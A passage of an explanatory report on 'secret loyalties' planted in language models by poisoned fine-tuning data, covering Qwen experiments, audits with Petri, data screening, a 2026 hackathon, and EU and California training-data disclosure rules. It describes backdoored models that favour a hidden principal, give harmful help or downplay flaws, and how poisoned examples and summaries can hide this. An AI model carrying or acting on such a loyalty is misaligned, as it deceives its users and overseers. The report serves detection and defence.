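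The loyal behaviour consists of helping a user with something harmful, and a small model with weak safety training will often do that for anybody. When Petri played an extremist who wanted to help A, the clean model went along, and the transcript looked the same as one from a model with a planted loyalty. An auditor who tested only the loyal 1.5B model would have correctly concluded that it was loyal to A, but would have concluded the same about the clean model. With 20 conversations each, the intervals are wide (22 to 61 per cent for the loyal model and 48 to 85 for the clean one), so the data don't show that the clean model was actually worse.

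A matched control is a comparison case that differs from the suspect in only one respect. The study used two kinds. The control models were the Qwen models before fine-tuning, used to check whether fine-tuning changed the behaviour at all. The control principals were four other politicians. The researchers repeated the ceiling audit of the selective 7B model with these politicians in A's place, to test whether the behaviour was specific to A or a general willingness to encourage extremists.

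Petri did detect the loyalty here, with three of its four scores distinguishing A from the other four politicians. The fixed techniques gave a similar result, with a detection rate of 18 per cent for A in 50 attempts, against 4 to 8 per cent for each of the others. The interval for A, about 10 to 31 per cent, overlaps theirs, so it is better to treat this as agreement with the Petri result than as proof by itself. At level 4, Petri's auditor seldom brought out the behaviour even for A, so there was too little of it to compare.

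Outsiders testing a deployed model can usually substitute one name for another, but they have no clean version of the model for comparison. Banerjee suggests using competitors' models as a partial replacement. A single attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company, so if one company's model is loyal to John Doe, its competitors' models probably aren't. Models from several companies could work on the same problem and check each other's results, and a disagreement would be a reason to look more closely. But these models are poor matches because they also differ in their data, safety training and politics for ordinary reasons. In Promptfoo's test, for example, Grok judged Musk's companies more harshly than the other models did, a difference that is hard to interpret. Banerjee also expects that one company may pull far ahead, leaving no comparable model to check its most capable one.

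### Reading the training data

The researchers had more success auditing the data than the models. They prepared three training sets in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the data was poisoned and the rest came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap AI model, to rate conversations from each set from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were as training data. The prompt did not mention politicians, loyalties or violence, so it did not tell Haiku what kind of poisoning to look for.

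The results below are for conversations that received the top rating. The intervals use the Wilson method, as they do for the study's other rates.

| Poison fraction | Rated 5 out of 5 | Poisoned among them | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6–79% |

The table rests on only 15 conversations. For the smallest poison fraction, the data are compatible with a precision anywhere from one in sixteen to four in five. The number of false alarms, two at each fraction, is more informative than the falling percentages. The screener was apparently no more likely to raise a false alarm in the more diluted sets, and its precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same at the tiny fractions that have sufficed for simple backdoors, false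 alarms would outnumber poisoned examples many times over.

Precision also leaves out the poisoned conversations that the screener rated below the top score. The earlier write-up describes samples of 100 conversations from each set. If the third version used the same sample size, the samples would have contained roughly 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, of which 5, 3 and 1 received the top rating. Counting only top ratings, the screener would have missed more than half of the poisoned conversations overall, although it may have rated some of those a 4.

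Lamerton and Roger argue that this doesn't matter much, because a defender has to find only one poisoned example. In the most diluted set, the single hit was a conversation in which the model gave guidance for political violence, and the two false alarms were explicit chats from WildChat. A person who read all three could tell them apart at once, and Lamerton and Roger think one such example in fine-tuning data should be enough to start a full investigation. The argument is good for data like this. Even without a screener, a person who read 100 random conversations at a poison fraction of 3.125 per cent would come across at least one poisoned example about 96 per cent of the time. The screener helped by cutting the reading from 100 conversations to three.

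Two things made the test easier than a real search would be. First, the examples were blatant. If the data had taught a model to describe Corvane's accident record a little more kindly, asking generally how concerning each conversation is would probably have produced low ratings. The researchers warn that other experiments have passed traits between models through data in which nothing looks wrong. Second, the clean data came from WildChat. A company's own fine-tuning set may contain many conversations about violence, because models learn from them how to refuse, and these could set off more false alarms.

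### How many poisoned examples the loyalty took

Fine-tuning the 7B model on the three diluted sets produced activation rates of 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent, from the least diluted set to the most. Each rate is based on 200 conversations. The intervals overlap, and the researchers see no clear trend. The diluted models still almost never activated under the wrong condition, and never for the wrong politician.

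The researchers lowered the poison fraction by adding clean data, so the number of poisoned exposures, meaning the times that the model trained on a poisoned conversation, stayed at about 48,000. At 3.125 per cent, that implies about 1.5 million exposures in total, compared with 384,000 at 12.5 per cent. The loyalty persisted despite the large amount of clean data, which fits the evidence that ordinary training often leaves backdoors in place. The experiment doesn't show whether a small number of poisoned exposures, such as 5,000 or 500, would have planted the same loyalty.

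A second comparison suggests that they might not. The researchers gave the same 7B model an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made it produce a fixed sentence in praise of A. The backdoor began working abruptly, somewhere between 640 and 832 training examples, and worked every time by 896. The loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 examples to reach an activation rate of 70 to 77 per cent. Both used the same training method, so the researchers attributed the gap to the complexity of the behaviour.

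This is the first experimental support for Kwon's prediction that planting a loyalty takes much more poisoned data than planting a backdoor, which would make the poisoned data easier to find by screening. But it is one comparison on one 7B model, and nobody tried to plant the loyalty with as little data as possible. A more capable model might also learn the loyalty from fewer examples, since it would need less training to recognise when the loyalty applies.

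The diluted models were harder to catch in a black-box audit than the main ones. Petri ran 100 conversations with each across the five levels. The loyalty appeared three times, all in the model with a 6.25 per cent poison fraction and all at the ceiling, where the auditor knew everything. The other two models never showed it.

The researchers attribute this partly to the weakness of the loyalty. It appeared readily in conversations that resembled the training data and much less often in those Petri generated, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught the models a narrower habit than intended. This complicates the audit results, because a loyalty that rarely appears when an AI model plays the right kind of user with full knowledge of the condition might also rarely appear with real users, in which case missing it would matter less. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-funded attacker could close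 the gap between the two kinds of conversation. The resulting model would do more harm, but an auditor who knew the condition should also catch it more easily, because the loyalty would activate more reliably.

On ordinary conversations, the diluted models had also drifted about six times as far as the main models, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the next word. The extra drift probably comes from the extra WildChat data. An auditor who treated larger drift as a warning sign would therefore have been most suspicious of the models in which Petri found the least.

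### The cost of testing every candidate

These results suggest a way to find a loyalty without knowing it in advance. The auditor could list the plausible principals and activation conditions, run a ceiling audit for every combination and look for a result that stands out. Lamerton and Roger propose this, but they think a brute-force version would take too much computation for even a moderately broad list. Banerjee is more hopeful, because the list of plausible principals is short.

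The cost is the number of principals, times the number of conditions, times the number of runs per combination. Take Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, an illustrative 40 conditions, and the 20 Petri conversations per combination that the study used:

25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 audits.

With Banerjee's wider list of 500 to 2,000 names, the total is between 400,000 and 1.6 million audits. Each audit is a conversation of many turns between AI models, followed by scoring. If each cost a dollar, the short list would cost 20,000 dollars and the longest 1.6 million. Many academic groups could not afford that, but a leading AI company could for a model it plans to sell to governments. Finding enough people to read the transcripts would be harder. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 3,300 hours for the short list and 267,000 for the longest.

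A first pass with five runs per combination would cut the short-list search to 5,000 audits, and the auditor could then spend more runs on the combinations that produced a hit. The selective 7B model showed its loyalty in half of the ceiling conversations, so this first pass would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. The method works less well for a model that seldom activates. Petri caught the diluted model in 3 of 20 ceiling conversations, and at that rate a five-run pass would miss it 44 per cent of the time. The candidates can also serve as controls for one another, because an auditor who tries the same condition with 25 names can see whether the model treats one of them differently.

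False alarms would offset some of the work saved by using the short list, which yields 1,000 combinations of principal and condition. If a clean model failed the auditor's test by chance 5 per cent of the time, about 50 combinations would look suspicious in a model with no loyalty. With 2,000 principals, about 4,000 would. Results from the untrained 1.5B model show that the false alarm rate could be much higher in a model easily talked into harmful help.

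Most of the disagreement between Banerjee and the researchers comes from the 40 conditions. Banerjee's list is short because it contains only principals, and Banerjee expects the misbehaviour to be fairly specific and predictable. This approach is close to right for a loyalty that is active everywhere, because the auditor needs no list of conditions, and 25 principals at 20 runs each make 500 audits. But for a narrow loyalty, an auditor with only the list of principals is at level 4, where the fixed techniques found the loyalty in at most 6 per cent of attempts on any model and Petri could hardly distinguish loyal models from clean ones. The number of possible conditions has no obvious limit. Forty might cover the situations in which a model could help a politician stay in power, but few people would have listed mining ministry staff before hearing of Corvane.

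The researchers suggest ranking the candidates by how likely and how dangerous they are, and grouping similar conditions so that one test can cover several. This seems the most realistic version of the search, but it depends on the loyalty also appearing under similar conditions, as it did in the looser 7B model. The more selective models in the study showed little sign of this.

### The July 2026 hackathon

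Others have begun to try such searches on models whose loyalty they did not plant. In July 2026 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held an event on secret loyalties with Formation Research. *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one of the local sites, which offered tracks on building loyal models, detecting them, removing the loyalty and assessing the threat. Participants had from Friday evening until the end of Sunday.

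One participant audited a 7B Qwen model from the organisers in three steps, treating it as a security team would treat a possible insider threat. The model answered direct questions with denials and general remarks about safety. The participant then gave it business and policy scenarios in which serving a principal would mean compromising its judgement. In these, the model played down security flaws in an invented software product and advised against disclosing them. Finally, the participant presented scenarios that differed only in the name of the entity. The model recommended strict economic measures and regulatory scrutiny for the control company, but for the target it defended market concentration, softened its compliance advice and suggested public relations strategies.

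Changing only the name is the right design because it rules out other explanations for a difference in the answers. But the result is very weak evidence that the model had a secret loyalty. The participant's public summary gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether the pattern was consistent or appeared in only a few striking answers. It also reports no comparison with an unmodified Qwen model, which might have treated the two names differently because of what its training data contained about them.

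There is also no answer key. In *sl-organism-a-7b*, the model's description on the sharing site Hugging Face, Alamerton asks participants to determine whether the model has a secret loyalty and deliberately gives no further detail. Alamerton defines a secret loyalty there as one that appears only under a narrow, private trigger. Favouritism across ordinary business scenarios doesn't fit that definition well, so the participant may have found a general bias of the underlying model, or nothing at all.

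A second project, 2vane's *LoyalLens*, seems to come from the same weekend and used a white-box method. *LoyalLens* trained pairs of small models on data that differed only in about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answers. One model in each pair learnt to favour an invented principal, while the other gave neutral answers. A linear probe on the activations separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held for a 1.5B Qwen model and for a model from another family.

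The project also tried to distinguish a model that merely likes a principal from one that treats the principal's interests as a reason to act. It measured how much a model favoured the principal across a series of decisions, and whether the favouritism grew with the stakes. The models liked the principal by this test, but did not treat the principal's interests as a reason to act. The distinction is useful to auditors because a model that only mildly likes its principal might never seek out opportunities to help.

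The two models are closely matched, which is the experiment's strength but also the main obstacle to using its method in an audit. Any two models with different fine-tuning can probably be told apart, but the matched data show that the loyalty caused the difference here. An auditor who received a single finished model from a company would have no matched model to compare it with. 2vane also reports that the probe's direction did not carry over from one principal to another. An auditor would therefore need a new probe for each principal, and building each one would require a model already known to be loyal to that principal.

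## What public summaries of training data reveal

Few outsiders will ever be able to read a company's fine-tuning data the way Lamerton and Roger could read their own, but two laws now require developers to publish a description of it. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI available to the state's residents. Lawmakers wrote both with copyright holders, privacy and consumer choice in mind, so any help from the laws in finding a planted loyalty is a side effect.

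### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The form covers every stage of training, explicitly including fine-tuning, and developers of open-source models must complete it too.

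| Line of the form | What the developer states | How much detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model, any base model, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date | Total text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links of large datasets | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data used of that type, such as text or images; a general description covers the rest |
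| 2.2.1 Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for what type of data | No names |
| 2.2.2 Other private data from third parties | Whether there is any, and what it contains | Names only if the public already knows of the dataset |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers, dates, kinds of website | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content; for small firms, 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower |
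| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from | General description |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated training data | Names of the generating models if they are on the market, general information about others |
| 2.6 Other sources | Anything else, including data that commissioned people wrote or labelled | Free description |
| 3. Processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | General description |

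The Commission set the level of detail separately for each source, partly to protect trade secrets. Developers disclose least about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about it. Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The form requires names for public datasets and scraped websites, which are mostly used in pretraining. Companies usually write, buy or generate their fine-tuning data, and they can describe it in general terms.

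The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market when the duty began have until August 2027. If xAI was offering Grok 4 in the EU in July 2025, its summary is not yet due. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether the developer used any particular piece of content.

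The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the Office.

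### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law) requires developers to post their documentation again whenever they release a substantial modification. The law counts fine-tuning as training, according to the National Law Review.

Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists twelve items that the "high-level summary" must contain. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (which can be a range) and their types. They must state whether the data includes copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also disclose any cleaning or modification, the collection period, the date of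 first use and any use of synthetic data. The law doesn't exempt small sources from being named, but it also doesn't define "high-level", and no official guidance explains what counts as a trade secret.

Two of these items would interest an investigator more than anything on the EU form. The sources or owners might include the firm that sold a batch of conversations. The date of first use might show that a dataset entered training shortly before release. Banerjee argues that a loyalty planted then would need the least protection from later training. But if someone added poisoned examples to a dataset that the company had already used for a year, the published date would be from a year before the poisoning.

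xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it is too vague and takes valuable trade secrets without compensation. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That left the law's constitutionality open. xAI argued its appeal before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. California can enforce the law in the meantime.

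### Filling in the form for a poisoned model

Suppose a developer trains a model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and then fine-tunes it on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. Of these conversations, 3,000 (3%) teach it to favour Corvane when the user works for the ministry that licenses mines. The smallest poison fraction in the Qwen study was close to this and still produced a loyalty. An honest and competent person fills in the EU form, and the correct line for the conversations depends on where they came from.

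| Origin of the fine-tuning conversations | Line | What an honest developer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors wrote them | 2.6 | "Example conversations, written by people we commissioned, to improve the model's answers" |
| Another AI model generated them | 2.5 | "Yes. Text", followed by the model's name |
| A data firm sold them ready-made | 2.2.2 | "English conversations on business and public administration", with no mention of the firm |
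| Users typed them into a chatbot | 2.4 | "Yes. Text, collected through our assistant" |
| The developer downloaded them free of charge | 2.1 | "Smaller public datasets of conversations" |

Each entry would be identical without the 3,000 poisoned conversations. They make up less than one token in three million, so the size band would not change either. A public dataset of 100 million tokens would also be far too small to name. If the developer had used 10 trillion tokens of public text, only datasets above 300 billion tokens would count as large.

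The form seems more useful when one company fine-tunes another's model and becomes the provider of the modified version. That company reports only the data it added, so its summary would be entirely about the 100,000 conversations. A reader might learn that the data concerned public administration, but not that 3 per cent of it favoured a mining company.

A California summary for the same model might add that the developer bought the conversations, that there were between 50,000 and 500,000, and that it first used them in March. These facts would help someone who already suspected the supplier, but they would be equally true of a dataset with no planted loyalty.

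### What developers have published about fine-tuning

Real summaries are at least as vague as these invented ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four in January 2026, plus a similar document for a Microsoft model, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker from the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

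The Lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. The best grades went mostly to small and open projects. A high grade would not show that a model was free of planted loyalties, because the evaluators scored the summaries without inspecting the training data. They also didn't penalise developers for answering "no" to a section's opening question and leaving the rest blank, so a false "no" would probably score as well as a true one.

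OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to fine-tuning data mainly in two places. Under synthetic data, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators and adds that unnamed internal and third-party models may have produced examples for purposes such as coding, reasoning and safety. Under other sources, it says that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of professionals producing samples of office work. It does not give vendor names, numbers of examples or dates for this data. Even for scraped websites, where the form calls for a list of domain names, OpenAI gives only categories such as patent repositories and legal resources.

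OpenAI also applies the same disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If it fine-tuned Astra again on another batch from a vendor, the sentence about vendors would still be accurate. The Commission requires an update to the summary, normally at six-month intervals, when new training data changes what the summary should contain. A few thousand more conversations from a source already listed might never require one, so readers might not learn that a model update had used new data.

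Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is even shorter. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data but does not state who wrote the prompts or expressed the preferences. Under other sources, it lists only physical texts. It describes Anthropic's private third-party datasets as "covering diverse domains and content types", a description that would fit almost any purchased dataset.

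The Polish project SpeakLeash fine-tuned its Bielik model from one of Mistral's. Blankvoort and colleagues report that it used an optional comment box in the model's public summary to describe training data from Polish and EU legal and administrative fields. Given this description, an auditor worried about a loyalty that appears only with officials could test the model on administrative questions first.

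### Why a true summary can hide a loyalty

In the worked example, the form failed even though the person filling it in was honest and knew the data. A more detailed form would help a little. If developers had to list every fine-tuning set with its supplier, size and date, a reader could ask about the 100,000 conversations from a particular firm, but nobody would find the 3,000 poisoned ones without reading them. Popular AI describes the same limit for an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She may get a source and a collection period to check, but California doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues more broadly that disclosure won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. For a secret loyalty, the missing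 information would include who approved a batch of examples and why.

Even a more detailed form would not reveal planted examples that the company doesn't know about. If a supplier slipped them into a delivery, or an engineer added them without telling anyone, a compliance officer working from the company's records would unknowingly leave them out of the summary. The Commission asks for accuracy and good faith, and the officer would be acting in good faith. Blankvoort and colleagues advise developers that a good summary depends on correct, up-to-date information about their datasets. The duty to publish may therefore push companies to keep better inventories of their data, which would help an internal investigation more than it helps the public.

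If the person behind a secret loyalty controls the summary, he may be able to hide the loyalty without lying. A chief executive who had ordered the Corvane conversations from a contractor could truthfully sign the line "written by people we commissioned". Penalties for false statements deter only people who would have to lie to keep their secret, which is seldom necessary under the present forms.

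Neither law requires developers to say whether any fine-tuning examples promote or protect a particular person, company or government, and which one. Regulators could add that question. An executive who knew of a secret loyalty would then have to disclose the principal, lie in a published document or leave a conspicuous blank. A compliance officer who didn't know of it would still wrongly answer "no", although the question might prompt someone to look. The question would need careful wording, because many developers could innocently answer "yes", for example if they had trained a shop's assistant or a guide to their own products.

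### What an investigator can still use

The most useful entries name the models that generated training data, because a model can pass a preference on to another through the data it generates. If investigators found a secret loyalty in GPT-5.5, they would know from OpenAI's summary that GPT-6 Astra had learnt from its output and needed testing too. They could not trace the influence of unnamed internal models this way. Anthropic's description would not help either, because it identifies its generators only as large language models, speech-to-text models and vision-language models.

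Naming data sources also matters when someone finds poison in public data. After the discovery of Pliny's planted text, for example, other developers that had trained on the same code repositories would have been the obvious ones to check. A full list of scraped domains or public datasets would help to identify those developers, but small datasets fall below the EU's naming threshold, and the largest developers have tended to list categories instead of names.

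A summary can also reveal unexpected kinds of data. Anthropic states that it may train on data derived from its employees' use of internal-only versions of its models. There are ordinary reasons to do this, and nothing suggests that anyone has misused it, but an auditor concerned about insiders would want to know who selects the staff conversations that enter the training data. Similarly, if a developer claimed to use only licensed material and then reported private data from an unnamed third party, the contradiction would justify a question even though neither statement mentioned a loyalty.

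Questions from the AI Office can matter more than the summary itself. The office can require a model's developer to provide documents and other information. According to Mondaq, a formal request must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An official could ask who supplied the fine-tuning conversations, who approved them and how the company compiled its description. A chief executive with something to hide could not answer all of these questions with one vague but true sentence. The company would pay the fines, though, so they probably deter careless suppliers and managers better than someone willing to sacrifice the company for a larger gain.

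If a company's leaders planted the loyalty, outsiders depend mostly on someone inside to report it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report to the AI Office anonymously. Companies that build products on a model can complain separately if they suspect that its developer has broken the rules on summaries, but the public complaints tool does not cover those rules. An engineer who knew that a batch of training data had come from the chief executive's office could compare it with the published summary. If the company had reported no commissioned data, the engineer could identify a specific false statement, which the Office could investigate more easily than a general suspicion about the model's behaviour.

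## Searching a training set for a few poisoned examples

An investigator who follows up an engineer's tip might obtain the fine-tuning data itself. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) note in *Localize-and-Detect*, a study of poisoned models, that methods for finding poisoned examples assume such access. Suppose the data consists of a million conversations, a few of which teach the model to favour Corvane. The investigator could read a random sample, have an AI model rate every conversation, search for particular names or ideas, or trace suspicious behaviour back to the examples behind it. How well each method works depends largely on the number of poisoned conversations.

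### Reading a random sample

If p is the poison fraction, a randomly chosen conversation is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that n such conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned conversation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 3.125 per cent, as in the most diluted Qwen data, a sample of 100 has a 96 per cent chance. With only 250 poisoned conversations in a million, p is 0.025 per cent and the chance falls to 2.5 per cent. An investigator who wants a 95 per cent chance must choose n so that (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which gives

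n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

If 250 conversations in a million are poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 12,000 chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At three minutes each, that would take one person 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

Small datasets are much easier to search. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so 1 to 4.8 per cent of the data was poisoned. Random samples of about 300, 100 and 60 examples, respectively, would have a 95 per cent chance of containing a poisoned one. But a company that adapts another firm's model with a dataset of this size could have one person read the whole set in little more than a week.

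A reader can also miss a poisoned conversation that is in the sample. If readers recognise only a fraction r of the poisoned conversations they see, p in the formula becomes rp. In the example above, a reader who recognised one in ten would need a sample of about 120,000 conversations. The fraction r might be close to zero for letters that are slightly lenient about Corvane's accident record, when each is read on its own.

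### How many poisoned examples a loyalty would take

The figure of 250 comes from the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with up to 13 billion weights. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Whether the backdoor worked depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

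The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave a similar result.

If an attack needs the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, an inspector has to read a constant share of the data to have the same chance of encountering one. With 250 poisoned examples, a random sample of 1.2 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That is 120 examples out of 10,000, but 12,000 out of a million, so developers with the largest datasets have the most to read.

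It is unclear whether 250 poisoned examples would be enough to plant a loyalty. The backdoors in these experiments were simple (gibberish, a switch of language, compliance with harmful requests), and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a loyalty would take more. The Qwen study offers some support, since it used about 60,000 training examples to plant one, but nobody looked for the minimum.

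If 60,000 of a million conversations were poisoned, an inspector would need a random sample of about 50 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the attacker needed to poison only 250, the sample would have to be about 12,000. Experiments that measured the smallest number of examples needed to plant a loyalty would show how much protection reading the data can offer. Attackers could also learn from them how few examples they need, so there is a case for publishing the results carefully.

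### Rating every conversation

An AI model can rate a million conversations far more cheaply than people can read them, but its mistakes add up when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations, or 0.1 per cent, are poisoned. An automated rater catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It therefore flags 900 poisoned conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 per cent. In general, if the rater catches a share s of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones,

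precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table applies both formulas to a million conversations, with the same rater throughout. The two reading columns give how many conversations a person must read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned.

| Poisoned conversations | Random conversations to read | Precision of the rater | Flagged conversations to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,250 | 95 | 74% | 3 |
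| 5,000 | 600 | 31% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 8% | 35 |
| 250 | 12,000 | 2% | 135 |

A precision of 8 per cent is enough to discover that something is wrong. A reviewer who reads the flagged conversations in random order needs to read about 35 of them, compared with 3,000 conversations without the rater. Even at 250 poisoned conversations, the reviewer would need to read 135 flagged ones, which would take one person a day. However, eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms in the third row and 45 out of 46 in the fourth, and a reviewer who has dismissed forty harmless conversations in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

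Cleaning the dataset is harder than finding one poisoned example. Reading all 10,890 flagged conversations would take about 545 hours, and the 100 poisoned conversations that the rater missed would still be in the data. The developer could instead delete everything flagged without reading it and lose only 1 per cent of the clean data. But this might remove useful examples of the model refusing dangerous requests, and the developer should keep a copy of the deleted conversations as evidence. The 100 that remain would not have been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in pretraining, but they may or may not be enough to plant a different behaviour.

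Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more poison does. If the rater in the example caught every poisoned conversation, precision would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of clean conversations instead of 1 per cent, precision would rise to 47 per cent. The developer could also run a second rater, with the same error rates, on the flagged conversations. This would raise precision to 89 per cent if the two raters made mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't, because both could easily flag a clean conversation in which the model refuses to help with an attack.

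The number of flags alone is weak evidence of poisoning. This rater would flag 10,000 conversations in a clean dataset and 10,890 in the poisoned one. To interpret the difference, the investigator would need to know the false-alarm rate for this kind of data very precisely. The assumed rate of 1 per cent may also be too low, since the screener in the Qwen study seems to have flagged about 2 per cent of clean conversations.

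### Searching by name and by meaning

An investigator with a suspect in mind can search for conversations related to that suspect, which is more useful than rating how concerning each conversation is. The simplest method is a keyword search. BM25, a standard formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for length. A search for "Corvane" would bring up every conversation that names the company.

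An investigator with the training data needs only the principal's name, because the conversations found by searching for it would also show the condition that triggers the loyalty. If Corvane gets its kindest treatment in conversations with staff of the ministry that licenses mines, a reader would notice the ministry. This is an advantage over auditing the model, where knowing the name alone seldom helped. Searching for each of Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals takes 25 queries.

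The name search is less useful for famous principals. A head of government may be mentioned in many thousands of harmless conversations, which would make the poisoned ones hard to pick out. The investigator would have to rate how favourably each answer treats the suspect, do the same for comparable people, and look for a difference. It would be better to do this separately for each kind of user. A few hundred poisoned conversations with one ministry's staff could go unnoticed in an average over tens of thousands of conversations, but they would stand out among the conversations with that staff.

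A keyword search also misses answers that help Corvane without naming it. Meaning-based search can find them because it turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A query about going easy on a mining company's safety record could find conversations that use none of those words.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested a search of this kind that uses the model's own activations. Like the probe for sleeper agents, it computes a direction from texts with and without a trait, then scores each training example along that direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for a much more elaborate method. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the simple method and 13 days with the elaborate one.

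Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the models, which then showed less of the trait. The simple search often did about as well as the elaborate method. But half of each dataset in the synthetic tests was bad, which makes any search look good. The rater from the table would have a precision of 99 per cent on such a dataset, compared with 2 per cent when 250 conversations in a million are poisoned. The speed figures would still apply to a search for rare examples, but the success rates would not.

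Investigators also need to search the data from every stage of training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used text patterns to filter questionable fan fiction out of a preference dataset, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. The model still tended to produce such stories more often after training on the filtered data than before. The team then found a substantially larger group of these examples in the data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. An auditor who had received only the preference data would have missed that larger group.

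In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon gives a reason to expect a search to find something: data that teaches a model to serve a person or organisation probably has to include content about them. For a loyalty dangerous enough to support a seizure of power, the data may also need examples of strategic reasoning, which would look odd among ordinary office conversations. Kwon thinks a loyalty needs a lot of data, and is less confident that each example would look suspicious.

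### Groups and outliers

An investigator without a suspect can look for unusual examples. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) does this in two stages. First, a small, independent reference model answers every prompt in the dataset, and the method marks an example as suspicious if any sentence of the dataset's answer has little in common with the reference answer. The method then groups the suspicious answers by their wording, giving more weight to words that are common in one answer but rare in the others. It treats the group whose answers are least alike as clean and the rest as poisoned.

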